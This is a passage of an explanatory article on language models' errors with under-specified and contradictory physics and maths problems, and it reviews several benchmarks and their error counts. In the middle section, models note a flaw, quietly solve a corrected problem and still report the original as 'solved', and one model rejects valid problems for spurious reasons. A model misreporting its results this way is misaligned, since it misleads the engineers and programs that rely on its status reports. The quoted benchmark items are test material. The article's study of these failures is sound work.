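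In a standard exercise, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Example 10.5 Exploding Projectile*, the projectile breaks at the top of its path into two pieces that "fly apart horizontally". A quarter of the mass falls back to the launch point. If the explosion happens at a horizontal distance d from there, the intact projectile would have landed at 2d. The pieces' center of mass also lands at 2d, so the remaining three-quarters of the mass must land at 8d/3, because three-quarters of 8d/3 is 2d. This calculation works because "horizontally" means that neither piece gains any vertical velocity, so both take the same time to fall.

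In an invented example, a projectile is 20 m above level ground, at the top of its path, and moving horizontally at 10 m/s when it explodes into two equal halves. The explosion sends one half upwards at 15 m/s and the other downwards at 15 m/s, and both keep their horizontal velocity of 10 m/s. We take g as 10 m/s², ignore air resistance, and measure distances from the point on the ground directly below the explosion.

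After t seconds, the upper half is at a height of 20 + 15t − 5t² metres, so it lands after 4 seconds. The lower half is at 20 − 15t − 5t² metres and lands after 1 second. An intact projectile would fall the 20 m in 2 seconds.

| Object | Time to land | Landing distance |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 4 s | 40 m |
| Lower half | 1 s | 10 m |
| Intact projectile | 2 s | 20 m |

The two landing points average 25 m, whereas they would average 20 m if both halves landed at the same time. A solver who knew only that the lower half landed at 10 m and used the shortcut to find where the other half landed would get 30 m instead of 40 m.

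Conservation of momentum still holds. For the first second, the centre of mass follows the path of the intact projectile. Then the lower half hits the ground, which exerts a force on it. If that half stays where it lands, only half of the mass is still moving forwards, so the centre of mass advances at 5 m/s instead of 10 m/s. It covers 10 m in the first second and 15 m in the next three, for a total of 25 m. The shortcut fails because it combines positions from two different times as if they were simultaneous.

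The same calculation works with letters. If the burst happens at height h and horizontal speed V, and gives the halves vertical velocities of +u and −u, their average landing distance is

V√(u² + 2gh) / g

When u is zero, this becomes V√(2h/g), the landing distance of the intact projectile. For any other u it is larger. *How far will a piece from an explosive projectile fly?*, a Physics Forums discussion, derives the corresponding condition for a projectile that bursts into two fragments at the top of its path. The fragments land together only if the explosion gives them no vertical momentum.

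The burst can also change the horizontal velocities. If the upper half leaves at 5 m/s and the lower half at 15 m/s, momentum is still conserved, but the halves land at 20 m and 15 m. Their average is 17.5 m, less than 20 m. So a solver who knows only that the projectile broke into equal halves cannot correct the shortcut with a fixed factor, or even tell whether its result is too large or too small.

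### Checks that miss the error and checks that find it

An answer can be too narrow even when the algebra is correct. If someone assumes simultaneous landing and then correctly calculates 20 m, repeating the calculation will just give 20 m again. Substituting the answer back into the equations won't reveal the problem either if the equations already contain the assumption.

Checking units usually misses the error too. In the bursting-projectile example, the correct average equals the shortcut's answer multiplied by √(1 + u²/2gh). That factor has no units, so leaving it out still gives a distance in metres. The missing γ in Qwen3.5-9B's Doppler formula also has no units. A unit check is more useful when a solver replaces a letter with a number. If a solver assumes a mass of 1 kg and writes the kinetic energy as v²/2, the expression has units of speed squared instead of energy.

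Asking the model again also does little to catch these errors. All four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts left out the phase in CritPt challenge 18, and all four misused the centre-of-mass argument. A user who trusted the most common answer would have become more confident in a wrong result. GPT-5.6-Sol had access to tools on these questions, but carrying out a calculation correctly with a tool doesn't test whether it covers the whole problem.

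Checking a limiting case can reveal that an answer depends on an added assumption, but only if the assumption fails in that limit. The small-angle formula for the thrown stone works at very small angles but fails at 90 degrees. In the bursting-projectile example, the shortcut works when u is zero but fails when u is very large, because the upper half then stays in the air for a long time and travels far beyond 20 m. For the claim about superconductivity, the useful limit is t = 0.

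Extreme values don't always reveal the problem, so a solver also has to consider the full range of each quantity. In the simplified coupling formula, φ = 0 and φ = 180 degrees give opposite signs but the same zeros. A solver who tested only these two values could conclude that the zeros never move, although they do move for any value in between. To catch such mistakes, a solver can list every letter in the problem, write down which values the text allows, and look for steps that hold only for some of them. This check would have led a solver to ask whether the parameters in challenge 18 had to be real.

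An added assumption may also change the answer very little. With a vertical speed of 2 m/s in the bursting-projectile example, the correct average is 20.1 m, and the shortcut's answer is only half a percent too low. A test problem should therefore use a value far enough from the assumed special case to make the error noticeable.

If a claim covers every situation in S, one counterexample refutes it. Ansari and colleagues report a mechanics question in which the reference answer, not the model, added a condition. A particle on a spring is also subject to a resistive force proportional to its speed. At a certain strength of resistance, called critical damping, the particle returns towards equilibrium as fast as it can without overshooting. The question is whether weaker resistance could ever bring it back to the equilibrium position more quickly. The reference answer is no, but GPT-5.6-Sol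 answered yes.

A calculation supports the model. Suppose a 1 kg particle on a spring of stiffness 1 N/m is released from rest 1 m from equilibrium. With half the critical resistance, it reaches the equilibrium position after about 2.4 seconds. With critical resistance, it is still about 0.3 m away at that time. The lightly damped particle then overshoots, but nothing in the question rules that out. The reviewer suggested that the author might have meant "without overshoot", in which case the reference answer depends on a condition missing from the text.

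One special case is enough to disprove a claim that a system is always superconducting, or to prove a claim that a transition exists. Another CMT-Benchmark question asks whether a system of quantum spins in two magnetic fields, of strengths h and g, has a symmetry-breaking transition at some finite h. It has one when g is zero but not otherwise. The statement was false according to the original reference answer, but GPT-5.6-Sol accepted it. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers added "at g = 0" to the statement and marked it true.

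An answer to a replaced problem needs a different check, because it may be correct over the entire range of the wrong problem. The solver has to go back to the text and find where the solution uses each stated condition. In one CMT-Benchmark question, a magnetic-type flux runs through a lattice in an alternating pattern, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the energies of a lattice without any flux. The formula didn't include the flux, which was a reason to recheck theKEY condition in the text. A missing quantity doesn't prove an error, since a thrown stone's range without air resistance doesn't depend on its mass, but the solver should be able to explain why the quantity dropped out.

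## Problems with missing or contradictory information

Some physics problems cannot be solved as stated because they lack necessary information or have contradictory conditions.

Suppose someone throws a stone over level ground at 20 m/s, and the text doesn't give the angle. The stone could land anywhere up to 41 m away. A solver who has to name one distance must assume an angle that the text doesn't support. The solver is at fault only if the assumption is unreasonable or undisclosed. If the answer doesn't have to be a single distance, the solver can also give a formula or ask for the angle.

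No situation satisfies every condition of a contradictory problem, so an added assumption has no situations to rule out. A solver can reach an answer only by dropping or changing a stated condition. The correct reply is to say that the conditions conflict.

Ambiguity is a different problem from missing information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, and under-specified if it poses a clear problem but lacks information needed to solve it. "How far does the stone travel?" is ambiguous because it could mean the distance along the ground or the length of the curved path. The solver has to find out which one the asker meant, whereas resolving a missing launch angle requires learning more about the throw.

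### Estimating what the text leaves out

Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of under-specified physics problems in *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*. They gave ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4, 40 homework problems from a college engineering physics course. ChatGPT solved ten of the 16 problems that supplied all the data (62.5 percent) and two of the 24 that left out data the solver had to look up or estimate (8.3 percent).

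Even the problems with complete data rely on conventions. One asks how strong a rope must be to pull a 500 lb log up a 30-degree hill with a friction coefficient of 0.8. The answer is about 596 lb if the rope runs parallel to the slope and the log moves at a steady speed.

Wang and colleagues attributed 14 of ChatGPT's 28 wrong solutions to a wrong model of the physical situation, eight to an unreasonable assumption about missing data, and six to a miscalculation. ChatGPT failed 22 of the under-specified problems, so bad assumptions explain at most eight of those failures. The 8.3 percent success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4 filled in missing information.

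A wrong physical model can hide the fact that a problem lacks information, as in a problem about the Millennium Tower in San Francisco. The tower weighs 140,000 tons and stands on a concrete slab 10 feet thick, which rests on 950 concrete piles. The task is to estimate the force each pile must provide to keep the building from sinking. The text gives the dimensions of the slab and the piles but not the density of concrete. ChatGPT divided the weight of the tower by 950 and got about 295,000 lb. It left out the weight of the slab and the piles, so it never needed the density. At a typical 150 lb per cubic foot, the slab adds about 32,000 lb to each pile's load and the pile itself weighs about 16,000 lb. This brings the total to about 343,000 lb, so ChatGPT's answer is 14 percent too low.

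In another problem, a driver travelling at 10 mph has left a coffee cup on the roof of the car and wants to stop without losing it. Friction can slow the cup at a rate of at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and roof, so the shortest safe stopping time is

t = v / (μg)

or 0.46 s divided by μ. ChatGPT assumed a maximum deceleration of g, which amounts to setting μ to 1, and warned that the real time could be much longer if the friction was weaker. Wang and colleagues put typical values between 0.4 and 0.6, which give times between 1.14 and 0.76 s. ChatGPT had disclosed its assumption, but the assumption was unreasonable, and it was wrong in the dangerous direction.

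When the researchers repeated the problem and added the words "step-by-step", ChatGPT derived the formula and pointed out that the coefficient of friction was missing. They told it to assume something reasonable. It chose 0.6, called that conservative, and answered 0.76 s, and the researchers accepted the answer. But a conservative estimate would use the lowest plausible coefficient. If the true coefficient is 0.4, the cup will slide when the driver brakes evenly to a stop in 0.76 s.

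Solvers can also mistake implied information for missing information. In a third problem, a sea duck floats on salt water with about 20 percent of its body submerged, and the solver must find how thick a layer of crude oil would have to be to drown it. ChatGPT listed the duck's density among the missing data and, when the researchers asked for estimates, chose 950 kg/m³. A floating body displaces its own weight of water, so the duck's density must be about 20 percent of the density of seawater, or about 205 kg/m³. Wang and colleagues give about 260 kg/m³. At 950 kg/m³, the duck would float with 93 percent of its body under water, which contradicts the 20 percent given in the problem.

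The wrong density for the duck also changes the outcome. ChatGPT put the density of the oil at 850 kg/m³, so a duck with the density it assumed would sink in the oil. A duck of 205 kg/m³ would float with about a quarter of its body submerged, however thick the layer of oil. If only buoyancy matters, that duck never sinks, so the question has an answer only if the oil changes the duck, for example by soaking its feathers. ChatGPT's assumption hid the possibility that the question might have no answer.

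ChatGPT pointed out missing information in only two of the under-specified problems. When it did, the researchers told it to make assumptions and then graded the final answer, so noticing a gap earned no credit. They ran each prompt once, on versions of ChatGPT from mid-2023. The results are weak evidence about current models, but later tests have found the same kinds of failure.

### How the wording of a ramp problem changes the physics

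A problem can be under-specified even if it seems complete. In *Descending an inclined plane with a large language model*, Dunlap, Sissons and Widenhorn (2025) gave GPT-4 versions of a standard exercise in which an object starts at rest on a slope and moves down. They varied the object, the verb and the surface, and kept the prompt so short that the model had to make several assumptions. The most important was whether the object rolls or slides.

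The choice affects the speed at the bottom. An object that slides without friction from a height h turns all of its potential energy into forward motion and reaches √(2gh). An object that rolls without slipping also has to spin, which takes some of the energy. For a round body of mass m and radius R, write the moment of inertia as kmR². Conservation of energy then gives

v = √(2gh / (1 + k))

with k equal to 2/5 for a solid sphere and 2/3 for a thin hollow one. From a height of 1 m, a sliding object reaches 4.43 m/s, a solid sphere 3.74 m/s and a thin hollow sphere 3.43 m/s. A basketball is close to a thin hollow sphere, so a solver who lets it slide gets a speed about 29 percent too high.

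Widenhorn, Sissons and Dunlap (2024) reported in *Analyzing the responses of GPT-4 to permutations of a standard mechanics problem*, an earlier account of this research, that GPT-4 chose rolling much less often for a basketball than for a solid sphere. Most people have seen a basketball roll, but "solid sphere" is a phrase from physics exercises about rolling, so the wording seems to have influenced the model more than the object did. Nearly half of the model's replies agreed with those of experts. Its inconsistencies also differed from those of twenty introductory students, so a teacher who knows which words mislead students cannot assume that the same words will mislead a model.

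Dunlap and colleagues found that even when GPT-4's answers were correct, it generally left out the assumptions needed to justify them. For example, a complete solution for a rolling ball has to include the assumption that the surface is rough enough. On a 30-degree slope, a thin hollow ball rolls without slipping only if the coefficient of friction is at least 0.23. As with the students who measured the light-emitting diode, the omission doesn't show whether GPT-4 had accounted for friction. But a student who reads the solution would not learn that the ball needs enough friction to roll without slipping.

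Some versions of the problem contained conflicting information that made them physically impossible. A simple example is a ball that starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a frictionless ramp. Without friction, nothing can make the ball start to turn. GPT-4 generally didn't mention such conflicts.

### Thirty impossible problems in mechanics

Much newer models often mention such conflicts, but some still mark the problem as solved. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid and a flawed version that differ in a single stated value or premise. A model that solves the valid version has shown it can handle the mechanics, so its reply to the flawed version is easier to interpret.

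The pairs come from five types of problem, with six pairs of each. In the flawed versions,

- a steel beam carries more than the load at which it collapses;
- a gauge reading conflicts with the way a beam lifts off its bed;
- a curved strip that should snap through is too shallow to snap;
- a turbine disc spins faster than the speed at which it bursts;
- a disc that a spin test has loosened on its shaft is supposed to be tight.

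To check the answers, Yang and Wang solved each problem with two independent numerical methods and kept it only if the results agreed to one part in a million. They also discarded problems in which another reading of the text would noticeably change the answer. Both methods use the same physical equations, so their agreement rules out calculation mistakes but not a wrong equation. For the two types of beam and the curved strip, they therefore also used OpenSees, a separate program for simulating structures. All 62 checks passed, and OpenSees confirmed every flaw in these three types. The disc problems have no such outside check.

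The prompt didn't warn the models that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a flawed problem as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

One pair concerns a 7.8 m beam resting on springy ground that can push the beam up but cannot pull it down. A load of 130 kN presses on the beam 3.7 m from its left end, and a load of 510 kN presses 6.2 m from that end. The heavier load, near the right end, tips the beam, so its left end rises by 3.49 mm. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that shows the left end has moved down by 2.84 mm.

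A short calculation confirms that the left end must rise. The two loads together act like a single load 5.69 m from the left end, or 2.11 m from the right end. The push of the bed must act along the same line to balance them. If the beam were perfectly rigid and its left end lifted, the pressure from the bed would rise steadily from zero at the edge of the contact area to a maximum at the right end. The total push would then act at a third of the contact length from the right end. The contact area would therefore be 3 × 2.11 = 6.3 m long, leaving the left 1.5 m of the beam in the air. The actual beam bends, and 2.15 m of it lifts.

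OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra reported that the gauge reading conflicted with the predicted uplift and chose "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also reported the conflict, but then ignored the gauge, solved for the lifted beam and chose "solved". Sonnet 5, an older Anthropic model, took the reading as proof that the left end had stayed down. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, based its answer on the reading without questioning it.

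Fable 5.1's reply was typical of three recent Anthropic models. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of the 11 ignored the gauge in a beam problem. In two others, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry. In the last, Fable 5.1 treated a supposedly tight disc as loose. The twelfth reply, also from Opus 5, used the impossible load, and its result describes a state the beam could not be in.

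AI raters judged whether each reply stated the flaw, without knowing which model had written it, and no human expert checked their labels. The finding about repairs is firmer because Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions of corrected problems. Eight of the 12 failures come from one type of problem, in which an unwanted gauge reading is easy to ignore, so other kinds of contradiction might produce fewer repairs.

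### How much the models differed

The first round of tests produced these results, each out of 30:

| Model | Valid versions solved | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
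| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A model that is good at solving problems won't necessarily reject an impossible one. Opus 4.8 solved more valid versions than GPT-5.5 but rejected only a quarter as many flawed ones. The last column helps identify models that refuse too readily. Whenever gpt-oss-120b rejected a problem, flawed or valid, it cited only the difficulty of calculating by hand, so its ten rejections of flawed problems don't show that it found any flaws.

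Older models failed in more varied ways. Sonnet 5 often did a calculation that should have revealed the flaw and then drew the wrong conclusion, as it did with the gauge. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 failures, but in five of those it still gave numbers for a state that cannot exist.

Yang and Wang also tested most of the models on 20 pairs of more standard problems, some of them with missing data. The seven strongest models, ranked by how many problems they solved in a separate difficult set, failed to reject 43 of 140 flawed versions (31 percent), compared with 13 of 210 in the harder pairs. In 25 of the 43 failures, the reply neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. The two sets contain different kinds of flaw, so this doesn't prove that easier problems make models less careful. The models may have done better on the harder pairs because solving those problems requires calculating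 the quantity that exposes the contradiction, whereas a familiar formula can give an answer to a standard problem without it.

### What happened when models could answer "flawed"

About a day after the first round began, Yang and Wang retested four Anthropic models with two versions of the reply format. In one, the models could answer "solved" or "cannot solve", as before. In the other, they could answer "solved" or "flawed", and if they chose "flawed", they were asked to name the type of defect and explain it in a sentence. Yang and Wang didn't tell the models to look for flaws in either version.

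| Model | Pairs | Flawed versions rejected: "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Valid versions solved: "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Both correct in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The increase in rejections was statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three models solved fewer valid problems with the new format. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also rejected two valid problems each, up from none. For Sonnet 5.5, the harm slightly outweighed the benefit. These are single runs, so chance may explain part of the drop in valid problems solved.

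The "flawed" option seems to have helped models find flaws as well as report them. In the first round, most of Opus 4.8's failed answers didn't mention the flaw, yet with the new format it rejected all 30 flawed problems. Being asked for a type of defect may have prompted it to look for one. In a smaller experiment with five Anthropic models and nine pairs, telling the models to check the problem had a similar effect. With the old format, they rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems in an earlier run without this instruction and 43 with it. They also rejected 43 with the new format alone.

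The retest also showed that such scores can be unstable. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 when Yang and Wang repeated the test with the same prompt. They could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its replies simply vary this much. A difference of a few problems between two models in the first table therefore means little.

### Missing premises in mathematics

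Mathematicians and computer scientists have built larger collections of flawed questions than physicists have. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) altered existing test questions to produce 1,129 with undefined quantities, contradictions or other faults. They gave 19 models both the original and altered questions. A reply to an altered question scored 1 if it explained the fault properly, 0.5 if it explained it partly and 0 if it missed it.

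Reasoning models did best. Grok-3-Reasoning averaged 0.89 and DeepSeek-R1 0.82, while GPT-4o, which doesn't produce long reasoning traces, averaged 0.61. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, answered 89 percent of the original questions correctly but averaged only 0.27 on the altered ones. All of these models are now old.

Whether a question contains a contradiction can depend on licensed assumptions, as one of the altered questions shows. Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds of it on rent, donates three-quarters of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter. The task is to find how much he has left. After the rent and the donation he has $500, so the $700 gift leaves −$200. Ma and colleagues treat the question as unreasonable and −$200 as a bad answer. That is fair if Zaid has no other money, which the closed-world rule permits a reader to assume. But if he has savings,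 he could make all three payments, and "he would be $200 short" would be a sensible reply.

Reasoning models also tended to get stuck, going back over their own work much more often on the altered questions than on the originals. Ma and colleagues show one such reply to the question about Zaid, but leave out more than 14,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces) in which the model repeatedly revises its answer.

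Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than ones that researchers plant. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, includes 99 questions that mathematicians submitted but reviewers rejected as ill-posed. Some contradict themselves, and others lack an assumption or have no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the fault. None of the 11 models tested reached 50 percent on average. GLM-5 did best with 49.5 percent, while GPT-5 reached 43.1 percent and Qwen3-235B only 2.7 percent.

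The models ranked very differently on solvable problems. On 340 difficult solvable questions, GLM-5 scored 9.6 percent and GPT-5 scored 26.4 percent. Scores on the solvable questions rose fairly steadily with larger models and longer working, but Son and colleagues found no such pattern on the ill-posed ones. They tested older models than the best ones Yang and Wang tested, so their results don't show how often the newest models would find these faults.

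Models can also ask for missing information. In the tests reported in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), reasoning models given incomplete mathematics problems did so only about 25 percent of the time, and about 50 percent of the time when the prompt told them to ask if they needed to. When they did ask, they usually asked for the right missing information. One common failure was a final answer that didn't match the model's own reasoning, similar to a reply that describes a contradiction and then ends with "solved".

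For some questions, rejecting the question is almost the same as answering it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes 800 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics questions. The unanswerable ones include equations with no solution in the stated domain, such as x² = −4 for real x. The reply "There is no real solution" rejects the request for a value of x, but it is also a complete and correct answer. Similarly, in physics, if someone asks when a ball thrown upwards at 10 m/s will reach a height of 10 m, the correct answer is that it never will, because it rises only 5.1 m. A test that treats every such reply as a refusal would mislabel correct answers.

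### Is it wrong to repair a question openly?

Researchers disagree about how to mark a model that fills a gap and says so. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built a test of 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises and a training method that gives each kind of reply a fixed reward. Applied to the cup on the car roof, their rewards would be:

| Reply | Reward |
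|---|---|
| Asks what the cup and the roof are made of | 1.0 |
| Gives the time as 0.46 s divided by the coefficient of friction | 0.6 |
| States that the problem lacks the information needed | 0.3 |
| States an assumed coefficient of 0.5 and answers 0.9 s | −0.3 |
| Answers 0.9 s without mentioning an assumption | −1.0 |

Wang and colleagues would have accepted the fourth reply as a correct solution. If ChatGPT had given the third, they would have told it to make an assumption and continue. The engineering course taught students to estimate missing quantities, while Tong and colleagues wanted to discourage models from inventing them. On Tong and colleagues' test, a small Qwen model's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 after training that rewarded only correct final answers.

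A fixed ranking of replies ignores how much a solver can know about the missing quantity. Ordinary knowledge of materials puts the cup's coefficient of friction between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the driver can rely on a stopping time of a little over a second. But if a puzzle asks how long a train takes to cover 100 miles and omits its speed, the solver has no such knowledge, and assuming 50 mph gives the reader almost no information. Fortus's physicists could solve a real-world problem only after making assumptions, so a marking scheme that penalises every stated assumption would penalise a skill physicists need. A better scheme would judge whether the assumption is plausible and whether other plausible values would change the conclusion.

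Readers shouldn't trust an answer more just because it states its assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines AI agents that search for information and write research reports in response to incomplete requests. The agents usually didn't notice that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead instead of asking the user. In three of four conditions, report quality fell more when agents stated assumptions than when they overlooked the gap. Agents may notice serious gaps more readily, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions made the reports worse.

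A solver who repairs a contradictory problem also has to decide which stated condition to give up. The models that ignored the gauge kept the loads and the description of the bed. That is the natural choice in an exercise, because the remaining data still determine every answer, but it could be a serious mistake on a building site. The gauge reading is a measurement, and if it is correct, the repaired solution does not describe the real beam. Either a load is in the wrong place, the ground behaves differently from the description, or something else is holding the beam down, and an engineer would want to know which.

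Whether the repair misleads anyone also depends on who reads the reply. An engineer who reads all of it will see the warning about the gauge, but a program that reads only the status will get "solved" and a set of numbers. In six of the 11 repairs that Yang and Wang found, the model also mentioned the flaw in a separate field for its reasons, which a program could in principle check. In the other five, the warning appeared only in the solution text.

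The response format was partly at fault, because it required models to leave the answers blank if they chose "cannot solve". A model that had found the flaw and had a useful solution to a corrected problem could not report both in the structured part of its reply. Choosing "solved" was still inaccurate, since no beam fits all the data. A better format would have separate fields for the status of the original problem and the solution to a corrected one. For the beam, a model could then report that the data conflict, give the uplift that the loads and the bed imply, and advise the engineer to check the gauge before using the result.

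## How common the error is and how reliable the counts are

Zhao and colleagues described non-existent assumptions as frequent in the 2025 version of PHYSICS but gave no number. For the 2026 revision, they examined 173 wrong answers from a single model, Qwen3.5-9B, and put 19 (11.0 percent) in this category.

### From 173 wrong answers to 794 problems

The 11.0 percent is a share of selected wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the model makes the error. For that, one has to go back to the whole test set:

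| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Test set | 794 |
| Every answer correct | 586 |
| At least one answer wrong | 208 |
| Wrong, cut off at the length limit | 41 |
| Wrong, left unclassified | 49 |
| Wrong, analysed | 118 |
| Analysed, with a non-existent assumption | 18 |

Zhao and colleagues excluded 41 failed problems in which Qwen3.5-9B used up its allowance of 65,536 tokens. They left another 49 unclassified because they analysed only answers with a clearly identifiable error. The remaining 118 problems supplied the 173 answers.

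Eighteen of the 794 problems, or 2.3 percent, are labelled as having this error. If the labels are right, this is a minimum, because 90 failed problems have no label. If the error were as common in those 90 as in the 118 labelled failures, the total would be about 32 problems, or 4.0 percent. If all 90 contained it, the total would be 13.6 percent. With only 18 cases, the 2.3 percent figure is also subject to chance, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.6 percent.

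Non-existent assumptions tie for fifth among the seven types of error when ranked by number of answers, but come fourth when ranked by number of problems. Misread figures account for 35 answers, many more than non-existent assumptions do, but they affect fewer problems. Those 35 answers come from only 14 problems, and two circuit problems account for 17 of the answers.

Zhao and colleagues checked the marking of answers much more thoroughly than the labelling of errors. A second language model re-marked 476 of Qwen3.5-9B's answers and gave the same mark as the first on 93.5 percent. Four people then judged the 31 disagreements without knowing which model had given which mark, and agreed with the original marker in 27. Zhao and colleagues do not say who or what labelled the errors, and they report no measure of agreement between raters for those labels.

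Added assumptions are hard to tell apart from neighbouring categories of error. The invented currents in the iron ring, the swapped cylinder radii and the molecule with one energy per site all resemble added assumptions, but they are labelled as lack of professional knowledge, misread figures and misunderstood questions. Those three labels cover 94 answers in total. If a second rater moved ten of these answers to non-existent assumptions, that category's share would rise from 11 to 17 percent.

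### The same error under other labels

A second count gives a much lower share. In *CMPhysBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 520 calculation questions about condensed matter, mostly at graduate level. They had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of 17 models into eight categories, one of which was "invalid approximations or assumptions". GPT-4o used that label ten times out of 6,476, or about once in 650. The share in PHYSICS is about 70 times as large.

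The models and questions differ, but the instructions to GPT-4o probably explain some of the gap. They list "using Newtonian mechanics in relativistic regimes" as an example of a conceptual error. Qwen3.5-9B made a similar error when it used the classical formula for the passing observer, so GPT-4o would probably have called it conceptual. The instructions also classify "ignoring critical constraints" as misinterpretation. In their discussion, Wang, Huang and colleagues list invalid approximations among the mathematical and logical errors, although invalid approximations have their own category.

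GPT-4o could choose several categories for one answer but seems to have rarely done so, since the labels average 381 per model, or at most about one per wrong answer. An answer that fitted two categories would therefore usually have counted in only one. The prompt for solving the problems also barred models from introducing symbols that the question didn't provide, which may have reduced the number of added assumptions.

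The labels themselves may be unreliable. When Wang, Huang and colleagues compared ways of scoring answers, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.56 with those of human experts, where 1 would mean the same ranking. A program that compares the structure of formulas reached 0.90. The table of error counts also looks unreliable. The figures for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are identical in seven of the eight categories. For OpenAI's o3, the share of mathematical and logical errors is 29.4 percent in the text but 39 percent when calculated from the table.

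One of their sample answers shows how uncertain a label can be even when the mistake is easy to find. A particle of mass M decays into two identical lighter particles of mass m, and the term −μΦφφ describes the interaction, with Φ for the heavy particle and φ for the light ones. The task is to calculate the heavy particle's lifetime. The two light particles can take their places in the interaction in two ways, so the decay amplitude, whose square sets the decay rate, is 2μ. The correct lifetime is

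τ = 8πM / (μ² √(1 − 4m²/M²))

o3 used an amplitude of μ instead. Its decay rate was therefore a quarter of the correct one, and its lifetime had 32π where the correct answer has 8π. The rest of its calculation was right.

The label printed with this answer is "mathematical or logical mistakes", but "conceptual" fits at least as well, because o3's algebra was sound and the rule it started from was wrong. Another rater might suspect an added assumption, because many textbooks write such an interaction with a factor of ½, which would make μ the correct amplitude. Under the definitions used here, it is an error of physics, since the question writes out the full interaction without the ½.

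Newer benchmarks count added assumptions together with other errors. For *PRL-BENCH*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 recent papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks and gave them to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of their four error types, derivation errors, includes both "unjustified and fabricated assumptions" and spurious formulas. Derivation errors made up about 8 to 13 percent of all errors for most models. This is close to the 11 percent in PHYSICS, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the category in *PRL-BENCH* is broader.

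The category also misses some added assumptions. Zhang and colleagues classed 64 percent of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as incomplete or unsupported responses. They report that in many of these failures the model kept restarting its derivation and added unsupported assumptions to keep it looking consistent. The same behaviour in another model could have counted as a derivation error. The tasks also require the solver to supply the method and much of the background knowledge, so raters have less information for deciding which assumptions a task permits.

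In *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to Olympiad-level physics problems. They assigned 31 percent to "physical perception", which covers misread set-ups and stated conditions, and 25 percent to "physical law", which covers wrong principles and laws applied outside their valid conditions. The percentages for the six categories add up to 101, although each answer received only one label.

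Two of the examples of physical-law errors are quite different. In one, the model took zero tension in a rope to mean that the whole system was in free fall. This added assumption narrowed the problem, and the model missed one of the two solutions. The other example asks whether a country between 20 and 50 degrees north can keep an unpowered satellite within its own airspace. The model assumed that an orbit could stay within those latitudes, which is physically false because the plane of every orbit passes through the Earth's centre, so the satellite must cross the equator or stay directly over it.

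The passing-observer error would probably get a different label in each of the four schemes:

| Study | Rater | Label that can include added assumptions | Share with that label | Likely label for the passing-observer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Not named | Non-existent assumptions | 11.0% of 173 answers | Non-existent assumptions |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Invalid approximations or assumptions | 0.15% of 6,476 labels | Conceptual error |
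| Zhang and colleagues | Not named | Derivation error | About 8–13% of errors for most models | Formulaic or conceptual error |
| Xu and colleagues | Not named | Physical law, physical perception | 25% and 31% of 100 answers | Physical-law error |

Averaging these percentages would not produce a meaningful rate. Two of the schemes have a separate category for the error but define it differently. The other two group added assumptions with other errors, so their share of the category is unknown. The percentages also have different denominators, all of which exclude correct answers. If a model makes fewer algebra mistakes but adds just as many assumptions as before, its percentage of added assumptions will therefore rise.

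### When the question or the marking is wrong

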